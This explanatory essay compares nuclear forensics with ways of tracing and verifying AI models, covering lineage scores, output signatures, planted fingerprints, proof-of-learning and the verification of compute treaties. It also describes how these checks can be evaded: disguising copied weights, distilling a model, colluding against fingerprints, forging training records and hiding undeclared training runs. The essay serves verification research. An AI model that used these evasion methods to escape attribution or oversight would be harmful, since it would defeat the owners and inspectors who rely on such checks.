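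Possession of highly enriched uranium also narrows the search. Mayer and Glaser accept the premise that only states can produce it, so anyone else who has some must have obtained it, directly or indirectly, from a state's stocks. Possession of Llama's weights doesn't narrow the search, because Meta lets people download them. If someone has a closed model's weights, they must have leaked, but the weights don't show whose copy it was. A lead cylinder can pick up fibres, dust and fingerprints in transit, but every copy of a file has the same weights. An owner who wants to know whose copy leaked must make the copies differ on purpose.

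### What editing removes

Some ways of altering uranium or a model remove more signatures than others:

| Alteration | What it removes or changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium: dissolving and purifying | Age, particle shape, most impurities | Isotopic ratios |
| Uranium: blending | The original isotopic ratios, by averaging | Diluted traces of each ingredient, such as uranium-236 |
| Uranium: enrichment | Uranium-235 content, particle shape, most impurities | Uranium-236, if the uranium had been in a reactor |
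| Model: reordering or rescaling hidden units | Hash, plain comparisons of weights | Lineage score, behaviour |
| Model: ordinary fine-tuning | Hash, some behaviour | Lineage score, tokenizer, most knowledge |
| Model: distillation into fresh weights | Hash, all resemblance between the weights | Some behaviour |

Reordering a model's hidden units or rescaling their weights is an easy way to disguise it because its answers stay the same. Suppose a hidden unit receives its input through the weights (1, 2) and sends its output through the weights (3, 4). Doubling the first pair and halving the second gives (2, 4) and (1.5, 2). If the unit's activation function doubles its output whenever its input doubles, the two changes cancel. But the cosine similarity between the old and new lists of four weights is only 0.80.

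The centered residual score avoids this because it starts by multiplying the two matrices together. The rescaling doesn't change this unit's contribution to the product, which is a matrix with rows (3, 6) and (4, 8).

*Training Leaves Traces* tests several comparisons on disguised copies, using the 52 pairs of small networks from its earlier experiment. A disguise counted only if it changed the network's outputs by 0.0001 or less. The table gives the AUROC for each comparison:

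| Disguise | Lineage score | Weight cosine | Distance between weights | Singular values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reordering | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Mild rescaling (0.5 to 2 times) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Strong rescaling (0.1 to 10 times) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Reordering and rescaling | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Both, then fine-tuning | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

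An AUROC of 0 means the comparison ranked every pair in the wrong order. Rescaling moved the copies so far from the original that unrelated networks looked closer to it. Rescaling did not degrade the weight cosine as the toy example suggests it should, so Thakur and Khoury probably calculated the cosine one unit at a time.

They also shuffled the hidden units of four public fine-tuned models. This lowered the cosine between Llama-2-7B and its chat version by 0.993, to at most 0.007. OpenLLaMA, which is unrelated to Llama 2, scores 0.089, so an examiner who relied on the cosine would have judged it the closer relative. The lineage score changed by less than one ten-millionth. Another method, which first searches for the original order of the units, also gave an AUROC of 1.0 on the disguised copies, but took 76 times as long on the small language models.

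These disguises didn't target the lineage score itself. When Thakur and Khoury altered a small network specifically to lower its score, the score fell to 0.083, compared with 0.084 for an unrelated network, and the error rose by 1.5 percent. Many copiers would accept that increase. However, the networks were tiny, with lists of only 64 numbers, and chance similarity is much lower in large models. A descendant of Llama-2-7B would need a score of around 0.0004 or less to look unrelated. Thakur and Khoury did not try this on a language model.

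A copier could also take only part of a model. Researchers copied different numbers of a network's 16 blocks, from none to all, into an unrelated network, and the score rose with the number of copied blocks. The score estimates how much of the model someone copied but doesn't identify which blocks.

### A student with fresh weights

Distillation removes the lineage signal, so the students in the language-model tests scored no higher against their teachers than unrelated models did. These students were not very close imitations, choosing the same next token as the teacher 79 percent of the time, only 1.4 points more often than independently trained models did. Closer imitation would probably not have raised the score, because distillation trains the student to match the teacher's answers, not its weights.

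So if a competitor distils a model without permission, comparing weights does not help the owner. The owner has to rely on similarities in behaviour, which are weaker evidence, or on records of who sent the model large numbers of questions.

Nuclear forensics has the same gap when someone steals knowledge instead of material. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, and Pakistan used them to enrich uranium. The uranium contained no material from a Dutch plant, so comparing samples would not have exposed the theft.

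### Imitating a composition

Forging an isotopic signature means giving material the composition of another source. Researchers at Texas A&M University developed a method that uses up to ten isotope ratios to infer which type of reactor made a plutonium sample, how long the fuel stayed in it and how much time has passed since. *Identifying Source Attributes of Spoofed Plutonium Samples using Isotopic Ratios* (O'Neal, 2020) examines samples that someone has manipulated.

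Each additional isotope ratio that an analyst measures is another that a forger has to match, as a simple model of blended plutonium shows. In this model, the share of plutonium-241 rises with the square of the share of plutonium-240, from 0.24 percent when plutonium-240 is at 4 percent to 2.16 percent when it is at 12 percent. An equal blend of these two batches contains 8 percent plutonium-240 and 1.2 percent plutonium-241, whereas plutonium that reached 8 percent plutonium-240 in a single reactor run would contain only 0.96 percent plutonium-241. An analyst who measured only plutonium-240 would mistake the blend for the product of a single run, but measuring plutonium-241 as well, and correcting for its decay, would reveal the difference.

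Mayer and Glaser expect a state that wanted to avoid blame to take the easier option of using material that no forensic database contains. They add that the states now helping to build these databases are the least likely to supply such material to anyone.

### Why a model's outputs lie on an ellipse

Making one model's answers resemble another's is easy, but *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) describes a property of the outputs that is much harder to imitate.

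Near the end of a language model, a normalization step scales a list of d numbers to a fixed length, which places it on the surface of a sphere in d dimensions. The last matrix then turns the list into scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying by this fixed matrix stretches and rotates the sphere into an ellipsoid, which Finlayson and colleagues call an ellipse for short. Every list of scores the model outputs lies on this surface, whose shape depends on the final weights.

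For example, with d = 2 the sphere is a circle. If a model stretches it by 3 in one direction and by 1 in the other, every output (a, b) satisfies

(a/3)² + b² = 1

The output (1.8, 0.8) passes, since 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. If another model stretches by 2 and 1.5, the same output gives 0.81 + 0.28 = 1.09 and fails. In the general case, a verifier takes a list of scores s, reverses the last steps and checks the length of the result:

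‖(W⁺s − β) / γ‖ = 1

W⁺ undoes multiplication by the final matrix W, and γ and β are the scale and shift that many models apply after normalizing. Online services report log probabilities instead of scores, but subtracting the average from either list gives the same numbers, so the check still works.

Finlayson and colleagues tested this on outputs from Olmo 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and gpt-oss. Every output was closest, by several orders of magnitude, to the ellipse of the model that produced it. The check also distinguished Olmo 2 from a checkpoint saved just before its training ended. A single list of scores was enough to identify the model, whereas most tests of text need many words.

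### What it costs to imitate the ellipse

Anyone without the weights has to work out the ellipse from the model's outputs. An ellipse in d dimensions has d(d + 3)/2 unknown numbers, and each output supplies one equation. For a width of 4,096, that means about 8.4 million outputs. Services reveal only a few probabilities per query, so the number of queries grows slightly faster than d³. Finlayson and colleagues estimated the cost from OpenAI's prices in September 2025:

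| Model | Width | Outputs needed | Cost of queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1.2 million | $1,056 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | at most about 4,650 | 10.8 million | $150,699 |
| Llama 3 70B, at GPT-4 Turbo's prices | 8,192 | 33.6 million | $16.5 million |

A wealthy forger could pay this, but the calculation that follows is harder. The standard way of solving n equations takes about n³ steps, and n here grows as d², so the work grows as d⁶. Finlayson and colleagues accurately recovered the ellipse of a model of width 64. A model of width 4,096 is 64 times as wide, so it would take 64⁶, or about 7 × 10¹⁰, times as much work. If the calculation for the smaller model took one second, the one for the larger model would take about 2,200 years.

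This protection is weaker than that of ordinary cryptography, because the work needed to solve for the ellipse grows only as a power of the model's width, d. Faster equation-solving methods exist for some versions of the problem, though even an ideal one would need work growing as d⁴. Finlayson and colleagues also can't rule out a way to produce new points on the ellipse without solving for it.

The protection depends on keeping the weights secret. Someone who has downloaded a model can read W, β and γ from the file, choose any point on the sphere and calculate an output that passes the check. Changing the final weights changes the ellipse, so a thief who fine-tunes a stolen model usually erases the signature. The ellipse can therefore link an output to a particular model, but can't show that one model descends from another.

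Finlayson and colleagues suggest that a law could require companies to give their ellipses to a trusted third party. If a user sued over a harmful answer that the company denied producing, the third party could check. Anyone able to check an output could also forge one, so the company would have to trust the third party not to fabricate evidence. A dishonest user could also save genuine outputs and put them together in a new order. To detect this, Finlayson and colleagues propose that the company could keep a record of everything its model has produced, or that the verifier could reconstruct the earlier text from each list of probabilities, which reveals a lot about it. If the reconstructed text doesn't fit the claimed conversation, someone has probably rearranged the outputs.

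### What ancestry proves

A high lineage score shows that two models are related, but not who made either of them. Meta released Llama's weights, so anyone can make a genuine descendant without having to fake the resemblance. Someone who wanted to embarrass Meta could fine-tune Llama to give harmful answers and publish the result under Meta's name. Comparing the weights would correctly identify the model as a descendant of Llama, but it would not show that someone other than Meta had made it.

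The number of possible makers and models is also growing. Cebrian, Abeliuk and Telle (2024), in *Can adversarial attacks by large language models be attributed?*, counted the models that people could make by fine-tuning each open model on at most one dataset. The count doubled about every six months. When they allowed combinations of datasets, it doubled in as little as 0.28 years, a twelvefold increase each year. People have made only some of these possible models.

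They also prove that text alone can't always identify the model that wrote it. If two models can produce exactly the same texts and differ only in how often they produce each one, no collection of those texts is guaranteed to separate them. The proof assumes that the examiner learns which texts appear but not how often. It therefore applies less to an examiner who can query a suspect model thousands of times and count its answers than to an investigator who has a few fraudulent emails and no model to query.

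Knowing where nuclear material came from also doesn't establish who is responsible for it. Mayer and Glaser point out that more than 90 percent of the world's highly enriched uranium is in American and Russian stockpiles. A stray sample could well come from one of them, and the isotopes would not show whether the government had supplied it or had guarded it badly. But a government is supposed to guard its uranium, while a developer that publishes its weights has deliberately given up control of them. Ancestry is better evidence of responsibility when the weights are secret, because a match then points to theft, a leak or a licence, and investigators have a limited number of people and computers to examine.

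### Tags in nuclear fuel

An owner can also add a mark that identifies the maker directly. Kristo, Robel and Hutcheon (2007), in *Nuclear Forensics and Attribution for Improved Energy Security*, proposed adding taggants, small amounts of another element that carry a code, to reactor fuel. The code is a mix of isotopes, because a reactor would destroy a code made of molecules but physicists can calculate how neutrons change the isotopes. Nickel has five stable isotopes, so it has four independent ratios. If a laboratory could reliably distinguish ten values of each ratio, nickel alone could encode 10,000 batches. Unlike a serial number, the code remains readable when police recover only part of the fuel.

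Several American national laboratories are now developing the idea, which they call intentional forensics. Scott, Marks and colleagues (2023) report in *Intentional Forensics* that dissolving and precipitating tagged uranium metal separated the added elements from one another, so a code based on their proportions would be lost. A code based on the isotopes of one element should survive, as uranium's own isotopic ratios do. Mixing the elements into the metal was also difficult, and only vanadium, cobalt and iridium turned up in nearly the expected amounts.

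Adorno Lopes and colleagues had better results with uranium oxide pellets. They added nickel, molybdenum and tungsten, each with an altered mix of isotopes, at 100 and 1,000 parts per million. These isotopic codes survived pressing and sintering, and they remained readable after the researchers mixed one part of the altered element with five parts of the ordinary one. Natural nickel contains about 1.1 percent nickel-61, so nickel altered to contain 50 percent would still contain about 9 percent after this dilution.

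The deliberate tags also changed the size of the pellets' grains, which is an unintended signature. Nickel made the grains larger at concentrations up to about 500 parts per million, while molybdenum and tungsten made them smaller. Larger grains could improve the fuel, and the pellets with moderate amounts of nickel stayed within normal specifications. But an examiner comparing the grains with those of untagged pellets could be misled.

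Scott and colleagues do not expect any single tag to last through the whole fuel cycle. Reprocessing is the hardest stage for a tag to survive because it separates the uranium, plutonium and waste, and a tag may follow only one of them. If plants reprocessed and mixed fuel repeatedly, its tags would mix too. A thief who tried to remove a tag would at least have to process the fuel chemically, which would destroy the pellets and could leave a new purification date.

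### Secret questions in a model

For language models, the closest equivalent to a taggant is the planted fingerprint. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* trained Llama-3.1-8B on 24,576 secret question-and-answer pairs with little loss of ability. The answers must be unusual enough to identify the model, but training it to give answers that are too strange harms its other abilities.

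The method takes an ordinary English question and ranks the possible next tokens by the model's probabilities. It sets aside the most likely tokens, which together account for 80 percent of the probability, and picks one of the next three at random. The result is a sensible answer that the model would rarely have given, with an average probability of 1.4 percent. More than 60 percent of the 8,192 planted fingerprints survived further training on a standard set of instructions.

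The random choice limits the rate of false accusations. An unrelated model can't know which of the three tokens the owner picked, so it matches each answer with a probability of at most one third. If the owner asks M questions and m answers match, the probability of at least that many matches by luck is no more than

exp(−(2/M)(m − M/3)²)

With 60 matches out of 100 questions, this is about 7 in 10 million.

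Proving ownership with a fingerprint weakens it, because the proof reveals the question and the answer. Other people running copies of the model can then block that question. Having thousands of fingerprints partly solves this, since the owner can discard each one after a single test.

Collusion is harder to stop. An owner can give each customer a copy with different fingerprints, so that a leaked copy can be traced, but customers who compare their copies can look for questions on which the copies disagree and avoid answering them. To counter this, the study puts each fingerprint in a random 24.3 percent of the copies. Any three copies then share some fingerprints that comparing the three can't reveal. With 2,048 fingerprints in total, three copies share about 29 on average. In simulations with 2,048 customers, the owner nearly always identified at least one of three colluders once the total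 exceeded 2,048 fingerprints, or about 500 per copy.

The number needed rises steeply with the size of the group, although a larger group has to pay to run more models. The researchers did not test collusion combined with fine-tuning.

Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *iSeal*, consider a thief who controls the whole service and can alter the answers before anyone sees them. Their method keeps part of the secret outside the model, in an encoder that scrambles the test questions with a key. It also accepts answers that are only similar to the expected ones and uses an error-correcting code to repair damage. They report success in every test on 12 models against more than ten attacks, some of which reduced the success rate of earlier methods to zero. The method needs a trustworthy authority to issue the keys and keep the test questions.

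Watermarks mark a model's text instead of the model. In one common design, a secret rule favours certain words at each step, and anyone who knows the rule can check whether those words appear too often. The provider must build this into the service, and detection needs a fairly long text. A person running an open model can switch the watermark off. But watermarks may help detect distillation, which comparisons of weights miss. Sander and colleagues found in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) that a model trained on watermarked text can pick up a detectable trace of the watermark.

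### False claims and false records

Several methods test ownership by looking for a property that a model already has. Some search for a strange string of characters that makes the model give a chosen answer, such as 314 when asked for a random number. Xiong and colleagues object that anyone who can query the model can find such a string and claim to own the model. Tests on weights have a different weakness in court, because a claimant who could demand a rival's weights for comparison could steal them by making a false accusation.

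Planted fingerprints prevent this kind of claim, but they prove only who planted them. A thief can add a fingerprint to a stolen model and present it as proof of ownership. The true owner should be able to produce an earlier copy without the thief's fingerprint, while the thief's copy may well contain both fingerprints. Registering the model and its fingerprint with an outside body before release would show more reliably whose fingerprint came first, though a thief could still register a stolen model if the owner had not.

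Records of training can also be false. Anyone who passes a model on can easily rewrite its model card, the description that comes with a released model. The Ruse courier carried a certificate of analysis, but the laboratory could measure the powder and didn't need to trust the certificate. An examiner who has only the weights can't check most of a model card's contents, such as the list of training data.

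In 2021 Jia and colleagues proposed a stronger kind of record, called proof-of-learning. The developer saves checkpoints during training, along with the data used between them. A verifier repeats some of the steps and checks whether each leads to the next checkpoint, within a small margin because computers don't reproduce training exactly. *Training Leaves Traces* points out that this doesn't help with models that are already public if their developers kept no such records. The records can also be faked. In *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, Rui Zhang and colleagues showed in 2022 that a forger with the finished model and its data could construct a record that passed the check, using much less computation than the real training.

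A developer could give stronger evidence than Upstage did by sending each checkpoint's hash to an outside body on the day it saves the checkpoint. The developer then couldn't fabricate the checkpoints after a dispute began, although it could still have registered checkpoints from someone else's model.

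## Could the signatures expose undeclared training?

A dated checkpoint helps a developer show how it trained a model, but an inspector may also need to find training that a company or government has not declared. Nuclear inspectors have long faced this problem. States give the IAEA a list of their nuclear material and activities, and inspectors check whether the list is accurate and complete.

### The particles from Yongbyon

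In its first list, North Korea described a single campaign, in 1990, to separate plutonium from spent reactor fuel. In May 1992, IAEA staff wiped surfaces in the radiochemical plant at Yongbyon with cloths. Mayer and Glaser report that laboratories examined more than 800 plutonium particles from the plant's glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle plutonium. The particles had different isotopic compositions and were produced in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

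Plutonium is much easier to date than uranium. Separation removes americium-241 from plutonium, and more then forms as plutonium-241 decays. There are about 5 americium atoms for every 100 remaining atoms of plutonium-241 after one year, 10 after two years, and 16 after three. The thorium used to date uranium builds up more than 10,000 times more slowly.

The laboratories dated individual particles, which mattered because an equal mixture of the three batches, if their isotopes were similar, would contain about 10 americium atoms per 100 and date to 1990, the declared year.

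The 1991 date is also harder to explain away than the 1989 one. Americium left behind by an incomplete separation makes plutonium look older, so a single campaign in 1990 could in principle have left some particles that dated to 1989, but none that dated to 1991 unless they had since lost americium. But a few specks of dust aren't enough to determine how much plutonium the extra campaigns produced.

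### Counting neutrons in graphite

A reactor can contain a record of its total output. In reactors like the one at Yongbyon, blocks of graphite slow the neutrons so that the uranium fuel can use them. Operators replace the fuel regularly, but the graphite usually stays in place for the life of the reactor. Over that time, neutrons change the isotopes of trace elements in the graphite.

Boron is an example. Boron-10 absorbs neutrons readily and boron-11 hardly at all. If Φ is the number of neutrons that have passed through each square centimetre of graphite, and σ measures how readily boron-10 absorbs them, then

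share of boron-10 left = e^(−σΦ)

For slow neutrons, boron-10's absorption cross-section σ is about 3.8 × 10⁻²¹ square centimetres, so an exposure of 10²⁰ neutrons per square centimetre leaves about 68 percent of the boron-10. Analysts measure the ratio of boron-10 to boron-11, so they don't need to know how much boron the graphite contained. When a reactor has run for a long time and the boron-10 is nearly gone, they use elements whose isotope ratios change more slowly, such as titanium. They then use a model of the reactor to estimate plutonium production from the neutron exposure, because neutrons from the same reactions also turned uranium-238 in the fuel into plutonium.

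Mayer and Glaser put the error at a few percent in the best case. North Korea had made roughly 30 to 50 kilograms of plutonium by 2008, so a 5 percent error would have been at most 2.5 kilograms, too little for a bomb. Graphite samples could therefore have ruled out a hidden weapon. In June 2008 the United States proposed taking samples, and in October North Korea agreed to scientific checks of its declaration, but the deal collapsed before anyone took a sample. So far researchers have only tried the method in exercises.

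The same percentage is less reassuring for a large programme. The United States and Russia each agreed in 2000 to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons plutonium. Five percent of 34 tonnes is 1.7 tonnes, enough for about 200 bombs at the 8 kilograms the IAEA assumes for each.

### The steps from a model to a violation

An AI chip has no equivalent of the graphite. When one job ends and the operator loads another, nothing in the chip is known to show how many operations it has done. An inspector would have to start from the product, the model itself, and work backwards:

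| Step | What helps | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain the model | No signature | The developer keeps the weights secret or deletes them |
| Show that it doesn't descend from a known model | Architecture, tokenizer, lineage score | The parent is missing from the library |
| Date the training | Knowledge of events | Knowledge gives only an earliest date |
| Estimate the compute | Architecture | The weights don't show how many tokens the model saw |
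| Compare with the declaration | Training records | The records cover only declared training |

The first step, getting a sample, is the weakest. Solar Open's 102.6 billion weights take up about 205 gigabytes at 16 bits each, which fits on a portable drive, and a developer can delete or encrypt the file without leaving anything like the dust in a glove box. If nobody releases or leaks a model, an inspector has no sample. Unreleased models do exist, and Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, points to some in a chart that Anthropic published in December 2026.

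If the inspector does have the file, the lineage test shows whether someone could have made the model with little extra training from one that anyone can download. A score near zero against every model in the library fits training from scratch, but also a distilled student or the descendant of a secret model. A high score doesn't rule out extensive undeclared training either, because the developer may have trained the known model much further. For example, Meta used roughly 2 × 10²² operations of extra training for the 7-billion-weight version of CodeLlama, and the model's lineage score doesn't reveal that amount.

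The date matters because an agreement takes effect on a particular day. If a model can reliably describe unpredictable events from after that day, some of its training happened later and either broke the agreement or should have been declared, much as the 1991 particles exposed a later campaign. This test would miss later training that used only older text.

### Estimating the compute

Rules on large training runs often count operations, the individual additions and multiplications. A common approximation for pretraining is

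training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Active parameters are the weights a model uses for any one token. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token. Making the prediction takes roughly two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the weights takes about four more.

An inspector can work out from Solar Open's architecture that it uses about 12 billion of its weights per token. The weights don't show how many tokens the model was trained on. If the inspector guesses between 5 and 50 trillion, the estimate of training compute runs from 3.6 × 10²³ to 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations. Upstage's stated figure of 19.7 trillion gives about 1.4 × 10²⁴.

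This tenfold range can still be useful. A model with 12 billion active weights would need about 139 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵ operations, seven times what Upstage reports, so an inspector could be fairly confident that pretraining stayed below that threshold. For a model ten times as large, the same range of tokens would give 3.6 × 10²⁴ to 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which includes the threshold.

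The weights may contain one faint counterpart to the boron. If a vocabulary entry never occurs in the training data, weight decay steadily shrinks its input weights. The boron calculation works because σ is the same in every reactor, but the rate of this shrinkage depends on the training settings. The inspector would need those settings to turn the shrinkage into a number of tokens, and some developers exempt these weights from decay.

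The formula also leaves out reinforcement learning, failed runs and the cost of producing synthetic training text.

### How outside estimates have fared

Outsiders have often had to estimate the compute behind closed models without knowing the models' size. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates for the company's Claude models had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the state of the art.

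Nesov's reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, shows how such an estimate goes wrong. Nesov had guessed that training for the Claude Opus 4 models began with about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The guess relied on a rule of thumb for the most efficient use of compute, that a developer trains on a fixed number of tokens, r, for each active weight. With N active weights, the formula becomes

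training operations ≈ 6 × r × N²

Assuming 650 billion active weights and 120 tokens per weight gives 3.0 × 10²⁶. After Anthropic's statement, Nesov changed the guess to 450 billion weights and 60 tokens per weight, which gives 7.3 × 10²⁵, about a quarter as much. Both sets of numbers are plausible, and no public information about the models rules out either.

The rule would have been unreliable even if the inspector had known the model's size. Solar Open was trained on about 1,640 tokens per active weight, so an inspector who assumed 120 would have estimated its pretraining at 1.0 × 10²³ operations, 14 times too low. Developers often train small models for much longer than the rule suggests because small models are cheaper to run once trained.

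### Working back from ability

An inspector could also test what the model can do and ask how much compute that usually takes. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of ability. They then related a model's ability C to its training operations F:

C = k ln F + b

Here k is the gain from more compute and b is the quality of the developer's methods. They estimated k at 0.168 from three generations of Meta's Llama models, and found that b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. The compute needed for a given ability therefore fell each year by a factor of

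e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

An error in the date causes a larger error in the compute estimate. If the compute needed for the same ability falls by a factor of 6 a year, it differs 36-fold between the start and end of a two-year window like the one for gpt-oss-120b.

The factor is uncertain. Ho and colleagues' estimates ranged from no fall to a 50-fold fall each year, depending on which Llama generation they used for k. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an older estimate, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, that the compute requirement halved every 8.4 months, or fell by a factor of 2.7 a year.

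Developers also differ in efficiency at any one time, so an inspector who assumes average methods will overestimate the compute used by the most efficient ones. That may be part of what happened with Claude. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish attributes much of the models' recent improvement to better algorithms and thinks the company trains more efficiently than its competitors. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended that rules for large developers start at 10²⁵ operations instead of 10²⁶, although McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most.

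If strong models need less compute, a secret run is easier to hide, and backslashN called Anthropic's figures really bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring compute. Nesov thinks the effect on such agreements depends on how much compute dangerous abilities need. If a model such as Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10²⁶ operations.

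A treaty could instead limit something that inspectors can measure in the model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. An inspector with only the finished assistant would also be measuring a model that later training had changed.

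### Re-running parts of the training

The simplest way to learn how many tokens the developer used is to ask it and then check the answer. Training records helped settle the Solar Open dispute, but a government with months to prepare might forge them. Researchers have already forged proofs under an early form of proof-of-learning.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes checks meant to catch a developer willing to spend more compute on a forgery than the real training took. The developer gives the inspector its data, code, settings and checkpoints. Before training, it must hash every document, combine the hashes with a short random number, and use the result to generate the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one character in a document changes both, which stops a forger from starting close to the finished weights or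 writing documents that steer the model towards them.

The second check, like the palimpsest test, relies on a model being slightly better at predicting text it has trained on recently. For each stretch of training between two checkpoints, the inspector samples the documents and compares the model's error on them with its error on text it never trained on. The advantage should be greatest at the checkpoint immediately after that stretch.

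The inspector can also repeat a stretch of the training, as in proof-of-learning, and compare the result with the developer's next checkpoint. Choi and colleagues calculate the error by dividing the distance between the two results by the average distance the weights moved in the two runs. If both runs ended 10 units from the start and 0.5 units apart, the error is 5 percent. The inspector then has to decide how much error hardware alone can explain.

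They tried these checks on GPT-2, with 124 million weights and 18 checkpoints. When they joined the beginning of one run to the end of another, the weights changed abruptly at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no sign of having memorized the earlier data. Adding invented checkpoints in between hid the abrupt change, but the sequence still failed the memorization check because no training had taken place between the checkpoints.

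Secret extra data was harder to catch. The memory check missed it because an inspector can't test undisclosed documents. Repeating the affected stretch of training exposed it, even when the addition was computer code amounting to only 5 percent more data. If the inspector samples 1 percent of the data, the memory checks use about 1.3 percent as much compute as the original training, and repeating stretches adds to that.

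The inspector therefore has to choose which stretches to repeat. If a share f of them is false and the inspector checks k at random, the chance of finding at least one is about

1 − (1 − f)^k

If a tenth of the stretches in a declared training run are false, checking 22 at random gives a 90 percent chance of finding at least one. The chance falls to about 2 percent if only one stretch in a thousand is false. Choi and colleagues concede that a modest amount of secret data in a few stretches would probably escape detection.

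Two designs make it harder for a developer to prepare only the stretches of training an inspector will check. In *SciCheck* (2026), the developer first records a hash of its checkpoints on a public ledger, and a number generated afterwards determines which stretches to repeat. The developer can then delete the other checkpoints, which saves a lot of storage. *OVIG* (2026) also has the developer commit to the optimizer's internal state, which is needed to resume most training runs accurately.

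Choi and colleagues' full scheme does not cover reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of the data during training and the developer can't hash it beforehand. The scheme also requires the developer to show the inspector its data and weights, which few companies or governments would hand to a rival.

### Looking for the missing chip-hours

These checks can show that a declared run happened as described, but not that it was the only one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore treats undeclared computing as a separate problem, which involves accounting for the use of every known data centre and making sure that nobody has a hidden one.

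*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a way to account for chip use in known data centres. The operator lists what its chips did, the inspector checks the list, partly by repeating some of the work, and the two sides work out whether the remaining chip hours would be enough for a violation.

A data centre with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips has 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. If the inspector can account for 95 percent of them, 1.08 million remain unexplained. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and if training achieves 40 percent of that, Solar Open's 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations take about a million chip-hours. The unexplained 5 percent would therefore be enough to pretrain another model like Solar Open. A limit of 10²⁶ operations is much easier to police, because exceeding it would take about 70 million chip-hours,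 more than three times the data centre's total.

Scher and Thiergart call the necessary infrastructure "a tall order" because both sides must trust the computers that repeat the work. They also discuss attaching a tamper-resistant processor to each AI chip to save snapshots of the chip's memory. These snapshots would give inspectors a sample even if the model is unreleased. But unlike the graphite, the processors have to be in place before training starts. Scher and Thiergart think that one version could be ready in under two years and fitted to existing chips.

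Some companies have begun to publish their own figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how the company divides its compute and announces a plan to let outside evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company. This helps with companies that volunteer, but a government hiding a project would not volunteer.

Hidden data centres are the hardest case. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the few factories that make them than search for buildings, partly because developers are learning to train one model across many sites. They give a site with 5,000 chips as an example of one that could join such a run. At the speed assumed above, 5,000 H100s could do Solar Open's pretraining in just over a week but would need about 19 months to reach 10²⁶ operations. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability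 sixfold, training a model of the same ability would take about three months instead of 19.

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, determined states will probably be able to get round the chip-based methods until much more research is done. The paper describes whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work as closer to ready. How well whistleblowing works depends on how many people know about the secret project and how loyal they are.
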